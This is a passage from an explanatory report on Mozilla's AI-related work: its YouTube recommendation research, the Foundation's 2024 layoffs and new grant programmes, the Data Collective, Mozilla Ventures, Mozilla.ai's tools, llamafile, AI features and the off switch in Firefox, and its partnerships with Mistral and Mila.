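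Both results could be right. The automated accounts only rejected one topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally. As Liu and colleagues point out, some volunteers may have watched more videos like the ones they had rejected, or also pressed YouTube's own buttons. So a determined viewer can probably clear a topic from the homepage, but an ordinary viewer who clicks once shouldn't expect much change. In the same researchers' survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44 percent didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. This supports Mozilla's complaint that people lack real control, but not its stronger claim that the buttons are ineffective.

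### Syed's cuts

Syed did similar work in her previous job, running the newsroom The Markup from its launch until its sale in 2024. Its motto was "Big tech is watching you. We are watching big tech", according to MIT Solve's *Nabiha Syed on Human-Scale AI and What We Shouldn't Build*. According to her official Mozilla biography, The Markup's journalism was referenced 21 times in Congress and inspired dozens of class action lawsuits.

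On 30 October 2024, four months after she started, Syed told the Foundation's staff by email that it was closing its advocacy and global programmes divisions. *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (Darmody, 2024) reported that a Mozilla spokesman, Brandon Borrman, put the cut at about 30 percent of the team but would not say how many people that was. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla's open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024) used an outside estimate of 120 staff to calculate that about 36 people would lose their jobs.

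Syed said the reason was focus. According to Slashdot's *Mozilla Foundation Lays Off 30% Staff, Drops Advocacy Division*, she wrote that reaching "the next peak" sometimes meant giving up excellent work, and that she wanted the Foundation to have a "unified, powerful narrative".

SiliconANGLE judged that the Foundation would struggle to keep fighting for an open internet with so many fewer people. It quoted an outside analyst, Rob Enderle, who thought the cuts would help Mozilla survive longer but that it would probably have to shut down unless it replaced its income from Google. Borrman replied that advocacy was still "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that it was rethinking its approach, but DIGIT noted that he gave no specifics.

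Two of the four outcomes in the 2020 plan, consumer demand and better laws, depend heavily on advocacy. The 2022 YouTube study came with a petition and a list of demands for lawmakers. A foundation can campaign without an advocacy division and can still pay for audits, but with fewer campaigners it will find it harder to make companies act on the results.

### What the Foundation funds now

The Foundation later rebranded. Syed explained that with "AI slop and surveillance capitalism running amok", it had to return to first principles and ask why people care about the open web, according to Briefly's *Nabiha Syed remakes Mozilla Foundation in AI, Trump era*.

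Its main new programme is an incubator, which gives small technology projects money, coaching and introductions to other funders. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) announced it in November 2025 with four teams. Three of them, from the United States, France and Paraguay, had already received Technology Fund awards in 2024, so the incubator partly continues the fund. The fourth, Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina, makes a tool that lets people without technical training look for bias in language models. Of the four projects, only this one was mainly meant to audit AI.

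The next group, Democracy x AI, has $1 million over 24 months. Ten projects get $50,000 each, and two of those then get another $250,000 each. As of June 2026, the Foundation had not named the ten projects. The group's priorities include algorithmic accountability, information ecosystems, transparency and community-led governance. Birhane is one of the incubator's advisers.

These programmes fit what Syed has said about accountability. At the incubator's launch she complained that decisions about algorithms, data and AI "happen behind closed doors", and said that whether AI empowers or manipulates people depends on who makes the choices. When she took the job, she said people could "dream, build, and demand" technology that serves everyone. The Foundation's petition *Add Your Name* calls for enforceable regulation of AI and rejects self-regulation.

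She also thinks that building alternatives isn't enough. In September 2026 she discussed "the things we shouldn't build at all" on MIT Solve's podcast. That position is harder for a grant-maker to act on, because the incubator can pay for a better product but can't stop a company from making a harmful one. Stopping a company usually takes a law, a lawsuit or public pressure, and the Foundation cut the division that worked most directly on public pressure.

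### Letting communities set terms for their data

Mozilla Data Collective gives people some say earlier, when developers gather data to train a model. It grew out of Common Voice, a Mozilla project to which more than half a million volunteers have contributed speech in hundreds of languages. In *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*, Gillin (2026) reports that as generative AI spread, some contributing communities began to ask who was profiting from the data they had given away.

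The Collective launched in November 2025 as a marketplace where the people who create a dataset choose its licence. They can share it openly, ask for credit, allow only research or teaching, limit its use to certain countries, or charge for it. For example, speakers of a small language could let universities use their recordings for free while charging companies that want to build a voice assistant.

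The Collective is a separate body within the Mozilla group rather than a Foundation programme. Its founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, is chief executive. By September 2026, when it raised $5 million, it had datasets in more than 450 languages, according to *Mozilla Data Collective Raises $5M to Scale a More Equitable Data Ecosystem* (2026).

This gives contributors more control than Common Voice did, but it is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's case for openness, because a dataset that only some people may use isn't open. The terms are also hard to enforce. They bind developers who get the data through the Collective, but not those who scrape similar recordings from the web. The community has to discover any breach itself, and by then a developer may have trained a model on the data, which is hard to undo.

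## What have Mozilla's fund and companies backed and built?

The Foundation's grants are a small part of what Mozilla spends. In its January 2026 *State of Mozilla* report, Mozilla said it had put $125 million into philanthropic programmes since 2020. It expected to spend about $650 million across the group in 2026.

### The $1.4 billion and the "rebel alliance"

Mozilla also reported about $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt. Surman told CNBC that it was forming "a rebel alliance of sorts", according to eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy*. The Star Wars reference describes a loose coalition of open source developers, start-ups and public-interest technologists that Mozilla hopes can be a counterweight to the largest AI companies.

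eWeek, citing Business Standard, wrote that Mozilla planned to commit more than $1.4 billion from its reserves. Mozilla's own wording was much weaker. It said it was "focusing" its reserves, its brand and its people on the problem, but not how much it would draw from the reserves or when. The budget for trustworthy, open source AI was about 20 percent of the year's spending, or roughly $130 million. That has to cover AI features in Mozilla's own products as well as start-up investments, developer tools, grants and fellowships.

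Firefox brought in $658.5 million in 2024. Another year like that would pay for everything Mozilla planned for 2026, leaving its $1.4 billion in reserves available. The reserves would cover a little over two years of spending at the current rate, and Mozilla may need them for that if its search income falls.

OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, almost 29 times Mozilla's reserves. Anthropic announced a $13 billion round that September, and both have raised more since. *Mozilla Mobilizes $1.4 Billion Rebel Alliance to Challenge AI Giants* describes the difference as a "staggering wealth gap". Mozilla can't afford to train a leading model and isn't trying to. It spends its money on the software around models and on small companies, where a few million dollars can still make a difference.

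Some Firefox users complain that Mozilla should spend the money on the browser instead. Mozilla replies that most of its spending already goes to core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird, which were allotted about 80 percent of the 2026 budget, or $520 million. Business Chief's *Can Mozilla's New CEO Make Firefox the Most Trusted Browser?* reports that Enzor-DeMeo told The Verge "priority one" was still to build the best browser, which is consistent with the budget. But many of the same users also object to AI inside Firefox, and a bigger browser budget won't satisfy them.

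### Mozilla Ventures

Mozilla launched its venture fund in 2022 with an initial $35 million, and the fund has since invested in more than 55 companies, according to GMI Post's *Mozilla bets on an open-source counterweight in the global AI race*. Split equally, the $35 million would come to about $640,000 per company, so the fund probably holds small stakes and has limited influence over what the companies do. For example, when a start-up with a platform for AI gadgets raised $9 million, two other investors led the round and Mozilla Ventures joined it.

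Mohamed Nanabhay, the managing partner of Mozilla Ventures, was previously deputy chief executive of the Media Development Investment Fund, which invests in independent news organisations around the world. Mozilla Ventures also tries to do good and make money, which Mozilla calls a "double bottom line". It judges companies by their commercial prospects and their fit with the Mozilla Manifesto, the group's principles for the internet.

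Three companies in the portfolio show what this means in practice:

- **Fiddler** monitors AI models that are already in use. If a bank scores loan applications with a model, Fiddler's software can alert the bank when applicants no longer resemble the people in the training data, or when approval rates for two groups drift apart.
- **Galtea** tests AI agents before developers release them. Mozilla Ventures' *Investing in founders that push the internet* argues that the real constraint on agents is now proving that they work reliably.
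- **Union.ai** sells infrastructure. Its software runs the many steps of preparing data and training a model in the right order, and builds on Flyte, an open source program that began at the ride-hailing company Lyft.

All three sell to organisations that build or use AI. Fiddler's alert goes to the bank, and the rejected applicant will probably never hear about it. Investments like these support the first outcome in the 2020 plan, better tools for builders, but they don't provide the outside scrutiny that the Foundation's audits did.

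Little is known about the results. Mozilla reports more than 50 equity holdings in its annual report but doesn't give their value, the fund's returns or any measure of what the companies have done for the public. Venture funds often take ten years to pay off, so it would be unfair to expect much profit after four. Social results needn't take as long, and Mozilla could already ask Fiddler how many of its customers have found and fixed a biased model.

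### Mozilla.ai turns from research to products

Mozilla founded Mozilla.ai in 2023 with $30 million to build trustworthy, open source AI. Moez Draief first led it as managing director, according to AI Engineer's *Mozilla.ai*. In this period it resembled a research laboratory, and its engineers worked on ways to adapt and evaluate language models. John Dickerson, who had co-founded the AI monitoring company Arthur, became chief executive in March 2025. Under him, Mozilla.ai has moved towards products that businesses might pay for.

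Its most useful free tool is probably any-llm, which lets a developer switch between companies that provide language models. Each provider has its own format for requests, settings and replies, so a developer who has built an application around OpenAI's models would normally have to rewrite part of it to try Mistral's. With any-llm, the process is:

1. The application sends every request in one standard format, with the name of a provider and a model.
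2. The tool translates the request and passes it on through that provider's official software.
3. It translates the reply back into the standard format.

To switch providers, the developer edits only the name in the code. They still have to retest the application, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

This gives developers some protection against a provider that raises its prices or withdraws a model. It doesn't particularly favour open models, since it makes moving from one closed provider to another just as easy. Mozilla.ai wasn't the first to offer this, as developers could already do much the same with LiteLLM or OpenRouter.

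A related tool, any-guardrail, does the same job for safety filters, including those that detect prompt injection. Participants in the second Columbia Convening had found that safety tools for open models often don't work together, and any-guardrail addresses that problem.

Mozilla.ai's commercial products build on this work. Its website, *We're building a future where AI works for you*, promotes two of them. With Octonous, office workers describe a task in ordinary language and an AI agent carries it out across their connected applications. Users can choose the model and approve each action before it runs. These controls give users agency in Mozilla's sense, though people who approve dozens of actions in a row may stop reading them. Users can also schedule tasks to run automatically, but it is less clear how much control they keep when they do.

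Otari gives engineering teams one place to direct requests to different models, set spending limits and store each provider's access keys. A team can run the open source version on its own machines. On the hosted service, according to the company's post *Otari*, it can also buy access to models and pay per token, the small unit of text providers use to measure usage. Both products were still in beta and free to use in May 2026, so they had probably earned very little.

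The company has also dropped things quickly. *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai*, its review of 2025, described Lumigator, a tool for comparing language models, as something people could "rely on". It also listed any-agent, which gives developers one interface to several kinds of agent software, as a 2025 release. Neither is on the current list of tools on the company's website, which gives no reason. Small companies have to abandon some experiments, and developers can keep using open source code after its maker stops working on it. But someone has to fix the bugs, so a business choosing between Otari and a rival would reasonably ask how long Mozilla.ai will support Otari.

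### A model in one file

Mozilla.ai also took over llamafile in 2025. The programmer Justine Tunney had developed it with Mozilla's support, and it became part of Mozilla Builders, a programme for independent open source developers.

A llamafile packs a language model's weights and the program needed to run them into one file. Previously, users had to find the right version of the program for their computer and install several other pieces of software that it depended on. The program in a llamafile is based on llama.cpp, an open source project for running language models on ordinary computers. Tunney combined it with Cosmopolitan, her own software for writing programs that run on Windows, macOS and Linux without changes. Once users have downloaded the file, they can open it and chat with the model in a browser, even offline.

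Windows won't run a program larger than 4 gigabytes, so llamafile users there have to keep the weights of bigger models in a separate file. Laptops also have far too little memory for the strongest open models. Within those limits, llamafile gives users more agency than anything else Mozilla has backed, because no company can read their conversations, raise the price or withdraw the model. For the same reason, no company can notice or stop misuse.

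Builders also ran an accelerator in 2024 for projects that run AI on people's own devices, and offered each project up to $100,000 without taking a share of the business. The projects included Open WebUI, a chat interface that people can host themselves, and Transformer Lab, an application for downloading, adapting and testing models. This was a cheap way to support agency, because the money went to developers who were already building something and anyone can use what they built.

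### AI in Firefox

Firefox reaches about 200 million people a month, far more than anything else in this part of Mozilla's work. In February 2024 the Corporation cut about 60 jobs, scaled back several newer products and said it would bring trustworthy AI into Firefox. Later that year it added an optional sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

Enzor-DeMeo went further when he became chief executive in December 2025, saying that Firefox would evolve into an AI browser. Linux Magazine's *Mozilla Plans to AI-ify Firefox* reported that he also promised AI would "always be a choice" and that people could easily turn it off. Many users still objected. In a Privacy Guides forum discussion of the announcement, *Mozilla’s next chapter*, one wrote: "Please, no AI in my browser. I don't even want the option." Enzor-DeMeo later called the backlash "a gut punch" and said he had deserved it.

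He responded by speeding up work on an off switch. It arrived in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026, according to Startup Intros (2026), and lets users disable all the AI features with one click or choose which ones to use. Enzor-DeMeo (2026) wrote in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that "Almost nobody used it." In the following months, about 1 percent of users turned AI off completely, and 3 percent turned off particular features. Users were more likely to reject features that resembled generative AI than older ones such as translation.

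Enzor-DeMeo warns against reading this as enthusiasm for AI, and he's right. Most people rarely change any setting, and some may not have known the switch existed. Those who felt most strongly may already have moved to another browser. If the 1 percent holds for all of Firefox's monthly users, it is still about 2 million people. The figures show that few users objected strongly enough to find the switch and use it, but they don't measure how many would have agreed if Firefox had asked first. An off switch lets people opt out, which falls short of the consent his essay's title refers to.

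The controls also cover fewer features on phones, because mobile Firefox has fewer AI features. Some newer iPhones use Apple's AI to summarise a web page, while other supported devices use a Mistral model on servers that Mozilla runs, according to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps*. People using the same feature may therefore be trusting different companies with the page they are reading.

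### The Mistral partnership

Mozilla buys this technology because it isn't building its own large language model. On 18 August 2026 it announced three partnerships for Firefox, including one that has an outside supplier retrieve information for AI. PPC Land concluded in *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries* (2026) that Mozilla had decided to buy the capabilities it lacked.

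A larger agreement, with Mistral, followed on 16 September. Mistral Small 4 became one of the models in Smart Window, a test version of an AI assistant that helps Firefox users make sense of long searches and find pages they have clicked away from. Smart Window was already available in the United States and Canada, and the agreement extended it to France. Mistral expects the United Kingdom and Germany to follow later in 2026.

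Describing their deal, Mistral says its models now "power" Smart Window, while Mozilla stresses that users can still choose among many models. Mozilla also calls Mistral Small 4 "open-source", but Mistral's own term for its models, "open weight", is more accurate.

Mozilla says, correctly, that it can recommend Mistral "without removing user choice", but the recommendation still matters a great deal. Search companies pay to be the default in Firefox because most people keep the default, and the low use of the off switch suggests that Firefox users treat AI settings the same way. Enzor-DeMeo has said that Mozilla has no incentive to push one model over another. Users can't judge that claim without knowing whether Mistral pays Mozilla or Mozilla pays Mistral, and neither announcement gave the terms.

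Mozilla's servers don't save Smart Window conversations by default, and partners such as Mistral agree to keep no data. That is more privacy than many AI services offer. Users still have to trust Mozilla and its partners, whereas someone running a llamafile can disconnect from the internet to make sure no company receives their data.

### Mila and the open layer

Mozilla and Mila announced an AI partnership in March 2026. Mila is a research institute in Montréal with a community of nearly 2,000 researchers and professionals. Mozilla called the partnership its first with a major AI research laboratory. Mozilla put an initial C$1 million into the first research project, according to BetaKit's *Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools*.

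On 17 September they announced a much larger project, a free "foundation layer" that would let an organisation run open models on its own machines. Mozilla justified it with its *State of Open Source AI* survey, which found that 79 percent of developers adding AI to their products use open models, but only 53 percent of teams put a system into regular use. Cost, security, maintenance and the work of connecting AI to other systems hold the rest back.

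The layer has two parts. The first is an open standard, a set of published rules for how components communicate with each other. If a hospital's search tool and its language model both follow the rules, the hospital can replace either without rebuilding the other. The second part is a working version of the whole system that an organisation can install, with controls over who may see which data.

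Mozilla's example is a small manufacturer whose staff want to search the company's manuals and old project files, draft reports and write code. The system could do this without sending the files to an outside provider. The manufacturer would avoid paying a fee for each request but would need suitable computers and someone to look after them, so the saving depends on how heavily its staff use the system.

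Mozilla provided the first C$5 million. Hypertec, a Montréal computing hardware maker, is adding C$1 million in the first year to help Canadian organisations install the system on its machines, which gives it a commercial interest in the project. The Canadian government also supports the project. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, said the government's backing for Mila was "in the tens of millions", but Mila was still negotiating the money, according to Nichols (2026), in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*.

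Other parts of Mozilla are working on the same problem. Otari already lets a team manage several models from its own machines, and in 2026 Thunderbird launched Thunderbolt, an open source AI application for organisations that want to control their data and avoid depending on one supplier. A common standard could make such products work together, but without one, Mozilla risks paying for three that overlap.

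By September, Mila and Mozilla had designed the architecture, chosen components for each level and tested that the whole system worked, but had not announced a release that organisations could install. According to BetaKit's *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* (2026), they expected to publish working technical standards within six months, which would be by about March 2027.
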